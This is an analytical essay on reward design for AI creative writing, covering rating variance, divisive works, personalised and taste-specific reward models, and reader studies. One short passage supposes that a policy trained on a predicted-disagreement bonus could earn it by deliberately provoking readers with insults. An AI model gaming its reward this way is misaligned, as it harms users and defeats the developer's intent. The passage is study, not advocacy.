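Optimising for average approval has a bigger downside than it seems to if middling scores usually come from divided audiences. For *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 short stories, with one surreal, one clinical, one melancholic and one witty story on each of three topics. Each of 115 readers read one story and rated its creativity from 1 to 7, straight after reading it and again after answering detailed questions about it.

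Stories with higher average ratings had less spread in their ratings. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was −0.71 for the first rating and −0.74 for the second. Readers mostly agreed about stories that averaged above 5.5 and disagreed more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. Sathya and colleagues conclude that a score of about 4.5 often reflects "polarization rather than mediocrity". They recommend that researchers report variance alongside the mean, but do not propose training on variance.

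Part of this pattern could come from the rating scale. A story can average 7 out of 7 only if every reader gives it a 7, which leaves no spread at all. The general rule is:

variance ≤ (mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean)

The rule holds because the product (r − minimum) × (maximum − r) cannot be negative for any rating r on the scale. The average of that product over all readers equals the right-hand side of the rule minus the variance, so the variance can't be larger than the right-hand side. The two are equal only if every rating is either the minimum or the maximum, as with story C.

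On a seven-point scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 3 for a story that averages 4. It falls to 2.6 at an average of 5.5, 2.2 at 6 and 1.7 at 6.5. Real ratings rarely reach this limit, but the top of the scale can still compress them. Two readers who both think a story is superb have to give it a 7, even if one of them likes it much more. Some negative correlation between average and standard deviation is therefore likely among stories with high averages, whether or not the middling ones divided their readers.

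The AVA photographs show the opposite pattern. Ratings tended to vary less for photographs with averages near the middle of the scale than for those with averages above 6.6 or below 4.5, even though a photograph averaging 5.5 could have a variance of up to 20.25. Most voters usually seem to have agreed that these photographs were middling. A developer can't assume that a middling average conceals a split, and would have to look at the individual ratings to find out.

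The story study is also small. Each story had between 8 and 11 readers, so two or three unusual ratings could noticeably change the spread of its ratings. Each person read only one story, so a strict reader and a generous one would appear to disagree even if their tastes were identical. A large standard deviation doesn't show that readers split into two camps, because ratings scattered evenly from 2 to 7 would also produce one. These ratings were for creativity. Readers rated their enjoyment separately, and different features of the stories predicted it.

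A developer could try to correct for the scale by dividing each story's variance by the largest variance possible for its mean. This would remove the built-in advantage of middling stories, but it fails badly for stories whose means are near either end of the scale. If nine readers give a story 10 and one gives it 1, the variance is 7.29, which is also the maximum for a mean of 9.1, so the story would count as perfectly polarised because of one reader in ten.

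### Variance and book sales

Sales offer another test of whether division has value, since people pay for books that they expect to enjoy. Sun (2012), in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, begins with a simple model of a reader's rating:

rating = v − t × x

Here v is the book's quality, x is the distance between the reader's taste and the book, and t is how much that distance matters. Most readers enjoy a mainstream book about equally because its t is low, while a niche book has a high t, so only readers whose taste it matches love it. Later buyers can infer from a wide spread of ratings that t is high.

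How a wide spread of ratings affects buyers depends on the average rating. When the average is high, most people are already interested, and a wide spread puts off those who are unsure that the book will suit them. Few people are interested in a book with a low average, but a wide spread suggests that the low ratings came from readers with different tastes, which gives buyers who think the book matches their own taste a reason to try it. Sun's model therefore predicts that variance raises demand only for books with low averages.

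Sun tested this on 667 books sold by both Amazon and Barnes & Noble, using data from January and May 2009. Sun compared how each book's ratings and sales rank changed at the two shops, which removes the effect of fixed differences between books, such as the author's fame. A wider spread of Amazon ratings went with better relative sales on Amazon only when the book's average there was below about 4.1 stars, which was true of 35 percent of the books. Sun estimates that raising the standard deviation of ratings by one star roughly halves the sales rank number of a book that averages 3 stars, and a lower number means better sales. The same change raises the number by about 30 percent for a book that averages 4.5 stars.

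All the books came from a list of bestsellers, so the result may not apply to experimental fiction that sells a few hundred copies. Earlier studies of other products had mixed results. Sun cites one in which sales grew fastest for beers with more varied ratings and another in which the variance of film reviews made little difference to box-office takings.

Sun's result supports the idea that a divisive book can be worth more to some buyers than its average rating suggests. If the same were true of AI stories, a developer might give the bonus only to stories with low average ratings. But the buyers in Sun's model benefit because they can see the spread of ratings and know something about their own taste. A chatbot's user normally sees neither the ratings nor any alternative. Showing readers several labelled drafts would put them in a position closer to that of Sun's buyers than training the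 model to write divisive stories for everyone.

Sun's example of a divisive book also shows that a book can divide readers without being difficult. In May 2010, *Breaking Dawn*, part of the *Twilight* series of vampire romances, had 5,132 Amazon reviews. About 48 percent gave it five stars and 21 percent gave it one. It was very popular and hardly experimental. A variance bonus would reward it for its one-star reviews, and an upper-tail reward with a cut-off of 30 percent would give it the maximum score.

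### Predicting disagreement

Training a model on readers' actual ratings would be very expensive. In Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing experiment, the model wrote 102,400 stories during training. Having ten readers rate each one would take more than a million ratings. A developer would almost certainly train a separate model to predict the spread of ratings instead.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested how well models can predict the variance in people's ratings of a text from the text alone. They used three collections of short texts that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. Some models predicted the variance directly. Others predicted the share of people who would give each rating and calculated the variance from those shares. A developer could also use the second kind for an upper-tail reward,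 because it predicts how many people would give the top ratings.

Both approaches worked moderately well, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance. The predictions bunched around the middle, so the models could usually separate texts people agreed on from texts they disagreed on, but were poor at separating moderate from severe disagreement.

Zhang and Çöltekin also wanted to know whether models could identify texts that split people into opposing camps. Their opposition index is:

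index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of people who gave low, high and middling ratings. The index is 0 when nobody gave low ratings or nobody gave high ones, and 1 when half the raters gave low ratings and half gave high ones. If ratings from 1 to 3 count as low and those from 8 to 10 as high, story A scores 0, story B 0.8 and story C 1. The reversed version of story B also scores 0.8, so this index doesn't distinguish devotion from dislike either.

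For texts with a true index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several reasons. Such texts were fairly rare, so the models had few to learn from. Most texts had only a handful of raters, and one or two careless ratings can make a text look more divisive than it is. Some of the disagreement also came from the raters' politics, experiences or understanding of the instructions, which a model cannot infer from the text.

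The results may not carry over directly to fiction. Stories are longer than these texts, people dislike them for different reasons, and the researchers used a small language model to process the text. A larger model trained on thousands of widely read stories might do better. But *Artificial Hivemind* also found that existing reward models match human ratings less well when people disagree, which suggests that the difficulty extends beyond offensive language.

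If a similar error occurred with stories, an automated variance bonus would be too small for the most divisive ones. This would limit the reward for story C, but also for story B. An upper-tail reward would also undervalue B if its model predicted ratings clustered around 6 and missed the four 10s. Training could also push the policy towards whatever the predictor associates with disagreement. For a predictor trained on texts like these, that would probably include insults and political jibes, so the policy could get its bonus by deliberately provoking readers.

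## Training to a chosen taste instead of an average one

Average approval, originality bonuses and rewards for a divided audience all give a work one score for all readers. Some critics think the single score is the real mistake. The ten invented readers rate story A 6.0 on average and story B 5.8. Giving B to its four admirers and A to the other six would raise the average to 7.6.

Such a system could misidentify many readers and still achieve a higher average rating than giving everyone story A. If it correctly identifies a share q of the readers in each group, the average rating is 4.2 + 3.4q, which is higher than story A's once q exceeds 53 percent.

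The most direct way to train a model to a chosen taste is to learn each user's taste. A developer could also train the model toward one deliberate artistic direction and accept that people who dislike it will use another product, or still use a single score but have qualified judges give it instead of a crowd.

### One artistic direction

In 2025 Krea, which makes image tools for designers, and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image generators, released the model FLUX.1 Krea. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement, describes the model as "opinionated" and free of the oversaturated "AI look". People who complain about this look usually mean waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bland compositions.

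Krea partly blames the automatic scorers that developers use to choose attractive training pictures. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a second-hand summary of Krea's technical report, one popular scorer favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Krea trained its own model in three steps:

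- It began with an early version of Flux that Black Forest Labs had not yet tuned for looks, because other open models had already settled into a style that was hard to change.
- Staff picked out pictures that met Krea's own standards and trained the model to imitate them. They added pictures made by Krea 1, an earlier model, to keep the training stable.
- Annotators who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses compared its pictures. Krea collected their choices with a clear artistic direction in mind and trained on them, often in several rounds.

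Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that Krea's team got better results from fewer than a million carefully chosen images than from larger mixed datasets. Public preference datasets had pushed the model towards symmetry, soft textures and dull compositions. Krea deliberately narrowed the model's output towards pictures its team thought were good, although developers usually treat it as a failure when a model's output narrows to a few kinds of picture.

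Krea accepts that a wide range of raters helps with legible text and correct anatomy, where there is a right answer, but thinks that mixing people's aesthetic tastes does harm. It gives the example of one person who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Either person's choices would give the model a clear direction, but a model trained on both sets of choices would please neither person.

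The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this could happen. Suppose each person likes a different style best and ranks the same bland compromise second. With two people, every comparison splits evenly, so the reward model scores both styles and the compromise equally and the policy learns no style. With three people, the compromise beats each favourite by two votes to one, a reward gap of ln 2, or 0.69. With ten, it wins by nine to one, a gap of 2.2. The more tastes a developer pools, the more strongly the reward favours a style that is nobody's first choice. In the three-person case, if the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1 and the starting model produces all four styles equally often, training makes the compromise about a thousand times as common as any one favourite. Real tastes overlap more than this, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

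The evidence that Krea's approach works comes mostly from the companies that sell the model. Black Forest Labs reports that people liked Flux Krea's pictures about as much as those of FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model. That comparison measures average approval, so it is odd evidence for a model built on a particular taste, and it may just mean that Krea's taste is popular. Guo and colleagues offer some independent support, because Flux Krea did best in its family when they asked for unconventional images, but their test could not show whether the choice of annotators was the reason. To test this fairly, researchers would train two copies of the early Flux model, one on Krea's choices and one on the same number of choices from a mixed crowd. People who share Krea's taste and people who don't would then judge both.

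Even if training to a chosen taste works, it serves only people who like the result. That is acceptable if several companies train to different tastes and users can choose between them, as readers choose between magazines. If one model dominates the market, a small team's taste replaces the majority's, as supporters of average approval warn.

### Qualified judges

The philosopher David Hume made the best-known case for trusting good judges in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepted that beauty depends on people's feelings, but he thought some judgements were plainly absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

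Hume thinks a good critic notices such details and also has sound sense, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and no prejudice. For him, the "joint verdict" of such critics is the standard of taste. Homer's poems meet it because they have pleased readers in different countries for two thousand years.

A developer could follow Hume by letting only experienced readers or artists compare outputs. This would probably change the reward, since trained writers and general readers preferred different prose in at least one experiment. The HPSv3 team did something similar by admitting only annotators who mostly agreed with professional artists. In Hume's story, two men taste leather and iron in a wine, and a key on a leather thong is later found in the cask, which proves them right. Agreement with artists doesn't provide that kind of proof, because an annotator may only have learned what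 artists usually like.

Critics have also rejected work that later generations admired. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon turned down Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, now one of the most famous paintings of its century. Hume thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but far more people now read Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* than read Addison. Ordinary readers in Hume's day already loved Bunyan, so their taste was closer than the critics' to that of later readers.

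Hume could reply that the Salon's jurors were prejudiced and therefore weren't good critics, and that time corrects such errors. This may be true, but a developer who needs critics to judge this month's outputs can't wait for later opinion to show which critics were good.

### How far professionals agree

A joint verdict also requires good judges to agree. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using about 15,000 judgements by 28 professionals from 13 countries. The professionals judged AI-generated website landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. All were members of Contra, a network of freelance creative workers where most of the researchers are based.

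For each prompt, four AI models each produced an output. A professional compared all six pairs, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how attractive it looked, and wrote comments. The prompts covered three stages of a project: finding an idea, turning it into a mockup, and refining the result.

Hopkins and colleagues report that the professionals agreed most on things they could check, such as whether text was readable or the output followed the prompt, and less on visual appeal. One advertising image received scores from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap.

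The study uses Kendall's W to measure how closely people's rankings agree, with 1 meaning the rankings are identical. W is easy to misread because random rankings by five people would still give an average of 0.2. With m raters, the average correlation between two people's rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1). The table applies this formula to two of the domains, assuming that each W compares five people, the number the study assigned to each domain.

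| Stage | Advertising images: W | Average correlation | Landing pages: W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.333 | 0.17 |

Reviewers agreed more about advertising images as they focused more on checkable details such as typography, which was mentioned in 3 percent of comments at the first stage and about 34 percent at the last. They agreed less about landing pages over the same stages. Early on, one model's pages were clearly better than the rest, but by the last stage all four models made good pages and reviewers increasingly chose by personal preference.

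A second statistic, Krippendorff's α, compares people's disagreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Hopkins and colleagues calculated it for each model at each stage in each domain. The 60 values range from −0.134 to 0.770. About half are below 0.15, and 12 are negative. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because each covers only one model's outputs. Those outputs are often similar in quality, and α can then be close to zero even if reviewers' scores are only a point apart.

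The published α values are also not broken down by criterion, so they don't show how much more the professionals agreed about following the prompt than about visual appeal. With about five people per domain, one reviewer with unusual taste could noticeably change any of these results, and the researchers acknowledge that the small group limits their statistical conclusions. The study is reasonable evidence that professionals share some standards and differ in taste, but it doesn't establish exactly which judgements depend on taste.

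Hume accepted that equally good critics can differ because of their temperament, age or country, and that a reader might like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He thought such differences were blameless and that no standard could settle them.

### Each user's own taste

If people often differ in taste without anyone being wrong, a developer could stop trying to settle those differences. Gârbacea argues that language models should learn what each user prefers, because training on many people's pooled choices gives everyone the majority's style. She calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in one size.

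The problem grows with the number of ways people differ. Suppose 60 percent of users share the majority's preference on each of formality, length and tone, and that these preferences are unrelated. Then only 22 percent (0.6³) are in the majority on all three. With five such preferences the share falls to 8 percent, so a model that always follows the majority fits very few people completely.

Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, which use continuous scores, and concludes from it only that any way of pooling preferences involves a choice of values.

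A personalised reward model can split the score into two parts:

r(user, output) = r_shared(output) + r_user(output)

The first part covers qualities that nearly everyone wants, and the second covers the user's own taste. A developer can then train a small set of extra weights for each user, or put examples of what the user liked into the prompt. Gârbacea considers the objection that this would cost too much for billions of users, and points to a system that serves thousands of these sets of weights from one graphics processor. New users remain a problem because the system has no data about them yet.

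Another objection is that today's models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried a system fitted to them, and that a high average can hide a minority who are badly served. The first reply is hard to test without building such a system. She would let a model adapt its style and tone to the user, but never its factual accuracy or safety rules.

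### A test with business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested whether a person's past scores predict their judgements better than other people's scores do. AI systems had written 307 product ideas based on patents in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry. Experts in each field gave 3,109 scores on six criteria, including innovativeness and market size. The experts often disagreed. For example, their agreement on the technical feasibility of materials chemistry ideas was α = −0.28.

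The researchers then asked language models to predict an expert's score for an idea. They gave one version of the judge only the scoring rules. An "aggregate" judge also received up to nine scores that other experts had given to other ideas, while a "personalised" judge received the rules and up to nine of the same expert's scores for other ideas. The examples always came from other patents, so the judge could not copy an answer.

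The first two columns of figures below show the share of ideas in an expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half. Random choice would give about 50 percent. These judges used Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The last two columns show α between the expert's scores and those of a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Criterion | Top half: aggregate | Top half: personalised | α: aggregate | α: personalised |
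|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59.4% | 63.8% | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 45.5% | 62.1% | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 68.1% | 56.0% | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 66.0% | 63.8% | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| User need | 61.1% | 61.9% | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 48.6% | 66.7% | 0.048 | 0.257 |

The personalised judge did better on most criteria, with the largest gains on technical validity, user need and market size. It did no better on innovativeness, the criterion closest to originality, and with the Qwen3 models it did clearly worse. This may be because the experts agreed fairly well about innovativeness (α = 0.33 for language technology and 0.46 for materials chemistry). When people share a standard, other people's scores are nearly as useful as their own. If that also held for fiction, a personalised reward would help less with originality than with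 style or subject.

Some of the gain came from learning how strict each expert was rather than their taste. In one example, an expert gave an idea about medical records 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it 2 and the aggregate judge gave it 4, although the two judges described the idea in much the same way. Strictness can't explain the top-half results, because a harsh expert and a generous one can have the same favourites.

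The comparison also favours personalisation because Hirota and colleagues checked both judges against individual experts. The results therefore don't show how well the aggregate judge would predict the experts' average. The aggregate judge's nine borrowed scores are also a poor substitute for a reward model trained on thousands of people's choices. Finally, business ideas differ from stories, because sales could show that an expert misjudged a market, but nothing similar could show that a reader was wrong to love a strange story.

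### Never meeting anything new

The most serious objection to personal rewards is that a system fitted to a user's past taste may never offer anything unfamiliar. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk. People's preferences develop when they encounter new or difficult things, and a system that always satisfies their current preferences removes those encounters.

The split formula also suggests a problem with unfamiliar work. If a user has rated only conventional stories, the personal part of the score has no evidence about experimental ones, so it will tend towards zero and the shared part will determine the score. A personalised reward could therefore turn back into average approval, and the user would get a strange story only if the general public liked it.

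Gârbacea proposes that developers maximise each user's satisfaction subject to a minimum level of variety. She adds that many people don't want to be stuck with what they already like, and a system could learn this preference too. Both ideas are sensible, but neither specifies how unfamiliar the extra work should be or how often it should appear. A user who dislikes nine strange stories may turn the feature off before reaching the tenth. Pooled training can also reduce variety. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to almost 70 percent more essays that took no side on a contested question.

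### Reliable on some things, steerable on others

Hopkins and colleagues recommend that developers train models to be reliably correct where professionals agree, and to stay steerable by users where professionals differ. For instance, a model should always spell the headline correctly but let the designer decide whether the advertisement looks lavish or plain.

The professionals' comments suggest that they already judged work in roughly this way. They ruled out unusable outputs, ranked the rest mainly by how well they followed the prompt, and used visual appeal to break near-ties. At the refinement stage, outputs with the highest usability score ranked in the top two 84 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those with the lowest score. This resembles a quality gate, with reviewers choosing by taste among the outputs that pass. But usability and visual appeal ratings had a correlation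 of 0.82 at that stage. Reviewers may have found attractive work more usable, in which case rewarding usability would also reward a particular kind of visual appeal.

*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes Krea's 2026 model as a tool for exploring many styles instead of producing one polished default. Training used separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding errors such as extra fingers. Users can steer the style by supplying one or more reference pictures, mixing them and setting how strongly each one counts.

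Training still gives the model a taste of its own, because another reward scores general attractiveness, based partly on choices by Krea's in-house annotators. Krea also trained a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, and found that it could settle on a single safe style that scored well. Lee and colleagues countered this by rewarding visual differences between the pictures made from a prompt. Variety quickly disappeared when they reduced this reward's weight too far during training, so they kept the reward on throughout.

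## Whether the raters, the averaging or the reward model is at fault

A chatbot may almost never write anything like story B for several reasons. Its developer may have hired raters who mostly dislike such stories. The raters may have split 60 to 40 against such stories, and pooling their choices hid the minority's preference. The reward model may predict the raters' choices badly. The cause may also be supervised fine-tuning, a stage before preference training in which most developers train a model to imitate example answers, because those examples may already be conventional.

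Each fault needs a different remedy. If hardly any raters like difficult fiction, the developer needs to recruit some who do, because a new pooling rule will not help much. If a large minority likes it but pooling hides their preference, the developer needs a different pooling rule rather than more raters of the same kind. A better reward model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also reproduce any skew in the ratings more accurately.

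A reward model could score story B 0.41 points below story A in any of three cases. Perhaps the raters split 60 to 40 for A and the model learned the split correctly. Perhaps the raters split evenly and the model was wrong. Or perhaps the raters split 60 to 40 for A, but the product's users would have split evenly. Because the score is the same in all three cases, only research that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed can show which is responsible.

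### The raters

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same texts to two groups of readers. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages from each author. Readers saw unlabelled pairs of one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written one. Each pair went to three of the MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and to about 20 college-educated general readers from a pool of 516.

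In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human text, and κ measures agreement between readers, where 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance. The fine-tuned models had extra training on each author's books.

| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Share choosing AI | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
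| Prompted models | General | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned models | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned models | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the votes because each one is the square of the ordinary odds. It divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one, and every pair contains one of each. At an odds ratio of 0.13, trained readers favoured human prose by close to three to one, although the ratio could be misread as nearly eight to one. The shares for the prompted models were calculated by taking the square root of the odds ratio to recover the ordinary odds, and the same method reproduces the published 58 and 70 percent.

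On these figures, the make-up of the panel decides which prose wins, even if the pooling rule stays the same. A pooled vote favours the prompted AI if fewer than about 24 percent of the raters are trained, and the human writers if more are. Pooling all 22 readers of a typical pair in this study, three trained and 19 general, would give the AI about 53 percent of the vote and hide the trained readers' clear preference for human prose.

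The general readers barely agreed with one another. Carelessness is unlikely to be the only reason, because the researchers excluded people who rushed and asked everyone to explain their choices. A reward model trained on only one judgement per pair from readers like these would learn little more than a slight preference for AI prose.

Both groups judged the same pairs, so the difference in the results must come from the readers, though not necessarily from their training. The MFA readers earned $75 for ten comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts between them, and people from similar programmes may share a taste. A preference for human prose is also not the same as a preference for original prose, though there is some sign of a link. The MFA readers tended to reject excerpts that detection software rated as machine-like,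 and clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that effect. The general readers did not penalise such excerpts.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the explanations from a very similar experiment. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

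Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, think that such differences between readers explain why earlier studies of AI writing contradicted each other. In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, ordinary readers preferred AI-generated poems to those of canonical poets, including Shakespeare. In another study that year, critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, but readers still disagree.

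Marco and colleagues looked for types of reader in five existing datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of themes and how much the mood varied. For each annotator, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that person preferred, then checked which features the predictions relied on. The annotators fell into two groups. Surface-focused readers, mainly non-experts, paid most attention to readability and rich vocabulary. Holistic readers, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, variety of expression and changes in feeling.

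This study is less able to separate the effect of the reader from the effect of the text, because experts and non-experts mostly read different stories. Of the 101 annotators, 68 were business students who judged film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model, while the critics judged work by professionals and larger models. Some of the difference between the two types of reader may therefore come from what they read. The method also measures how much a feature affected a reader's choices but not in which direction, so a reader who loves long sentences could look the same as one who hates them.

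If general readers prefer smoother prose, a developer who wants original writing could hire trained readers and keep averaging the ratings. The two lower rows of the table make that conclusion less certain.

### Originality or skilled imitation

Trained readers stopped preferring human prose once the models were fine-tuned on books by the authors they were imitating. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into prose. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent of the time for closeness to the author's style.

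Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a similar reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when the models were only prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62 percent after fine-tuning. This experiment also compared 28 MFA writers with three models at imitating 50 authors, and it probably shares much of its data with the other study, so it is not independent confirmation. Its percentages may be higher because of how the votes were counted. If three readers judged each pair independently and the majority decided, human prose with 73 percent of the votes would win about 82 percent of the pairs, and AI prose with 58 percent of the votes would win about 62 percent.

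These results show that trained readers disliked the default style of AI prose, not AI prose as such. A little fine-tuning, at a median cost of $81 per author, removed much of what they disliked. The fine-tuned models started from GPT-4o, which had already been through preference training, so that training had not destroyed the ability to write in other ways. The fine-tuning involved no new raters, reward model or pooling rule, but its success doesn't reveal which earlier stage of training produced the default style.

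The case for calling the results original is that the models did not copy. Their excerpts shared little wording with the real passages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task still required choices of words, syntax and narrative framing. Readers who judged quality did not see the author's own passage, so they were not simply rewarding resemblance to it.

Still, the experiment mainly tested imitation. The instructions specified both the author's style and the events of an existing passage, and the judges of style rewarded closeness to the original. An excerpt that passes for Han Kang's can't be original in style. The human writers were also asked to imitate rather than write in their own voices, which is what writing programmes teach and where an original writer would have the advantage. A model that imitates 30 distinctive authors offers much more variety than the usual chatbot,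 but those authors invented the styles.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI excerpts. Many had lost confidence in their judgement, and some now valued writing for its process and intention rather than its polish. A reward model given only the text could not measure process or intention.

### The reward model

Averaging readers' ratings does harm only when readers disagree, but a reward model that predicts badly makes mistakes even when they agree. The difference matters because a developer can fix bad predictions and still optimise for average approval.

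*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company ByteDance, tests how well reward models predict which of two creative texts people prefer. It uses 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, written by twenty language models. The team removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or obvious departures from the prompt, and avoided pairs with very different lengths, so that a reward model could not succeed by spotting errors or favouring length. Trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

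Standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the preferred text 52.7 percent of the time on average, barely better than chance. A reward model that writes out its reasoning first reached 81.8 percent, but that is the best result of a single model in one language.

| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral, 7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1, 8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
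| Skywork on Gemma 2, 27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath, 7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1 on DeepSeek-Qwen, 7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 on DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 on Qwen2.5, 7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three reasoning models averaged about 65 percent across both languages. In English, the best standard model did as well as a reasoning model twice its size. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges averaged only 53.9 percent, and those that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the rest. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain why the best model did so well. In *LitBench*'s tests on Reddit stories, reward models that wrote out their reasons did worse than those that didn't.

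The weakness of standard models is real, though their low average is also less informative than it looks. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, whose published English scores match those of the larger Skywork model in seven of eight genres. One of the two sets is probably a mistake, but leaving out both would raise the average only to about 55 percent.

The team dropped the most divisive pairs, so disagreement among its annotators cannot explain much of the failure. But the reward models had learned from choices that other people made for other purposes, while the annotators used a scale that ranked creative work above competent, predictable work. If ordinary raters prefer the competent text, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would fail this test. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned badly from one that has learned a different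 group's taste. *LitBench* suggests that the difference in taste is important, since a standard reward model did much better on its test after training on votes from the same forum as the test data.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, give a further reason to doubt that explicit reasoning is the remedy. They compared two models that predicted which r/WritingPrompts stories would win upvotes. One learned directly from the stories and votes. The other used only each story's scores on a long list of written criteria, such as whether its rhythm holds up when read aloud. Language models proposed the criteria and scored the stories.

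The model trained on the stories had an area under the curve of 0.79, where chance is 0.5, and the criteria had 0.67. The criteria's margin over chance was therefore 57 percent of the model's, or (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5). Some of the model's lead came from features unrelated to quality. Correcting for these lowered its score towards 0.73, which would raise the criteria's share to roughly 70 percent. Better instructions and stronger judges did not close the remaining gap.

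Novelty may be part of what the criteria missed. Two annotators examined texts from several fields that scored highly with the trained model but not under the criteria. They most often noticed clear writing and twists, but also new ideas or styles. People could recognise these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. A reward model that learns from votes may therefore favour some originality that an AI judge with a checklist would miss.

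Spangher and colleagues found no such gap for curated best-of lists of fiction. Across all the fields they studied, criteria tended to capture expert selections better than they captured community votes. A judge that reasons from written criteria may therefore suit a developer who wants to follow experts, but it would miss some of what a crowd likes.

### The training stages

Even a reward model that predicts votes perfectly can lead to monotonous writing, because strong optimisation causes preference collapse. Results from real models are more mixed. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models from the same families write stories for 100 prompts. Preference-tuned models used more varied wording than models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning (effect size 1.48, where anything above 0.8 counts as large), but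 their stories differed less in concept and theme (effect size −2.39).

Shypula and colleagues argue that variety among bad stories has little use, so they combine the two qualities. For a pair of stories, their measure is:

quality of the first × quality of the second × difference between them

On this measure, preference tuning increased diversity, with an effect size of 1.54. But the measure can rise even when stories grow more alike. Suppose two stories each score 0.5 for quality and differ by 0.6, which gives a result of 0.15. If tuning raises both quality scores to 0.8 and cuts the difference to 0.4, the result rises to 0.26. The measure makes sense for someone who would discard the weak stories. However, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, and if it underrates difficult stories, the measure gives little weight to their differences.

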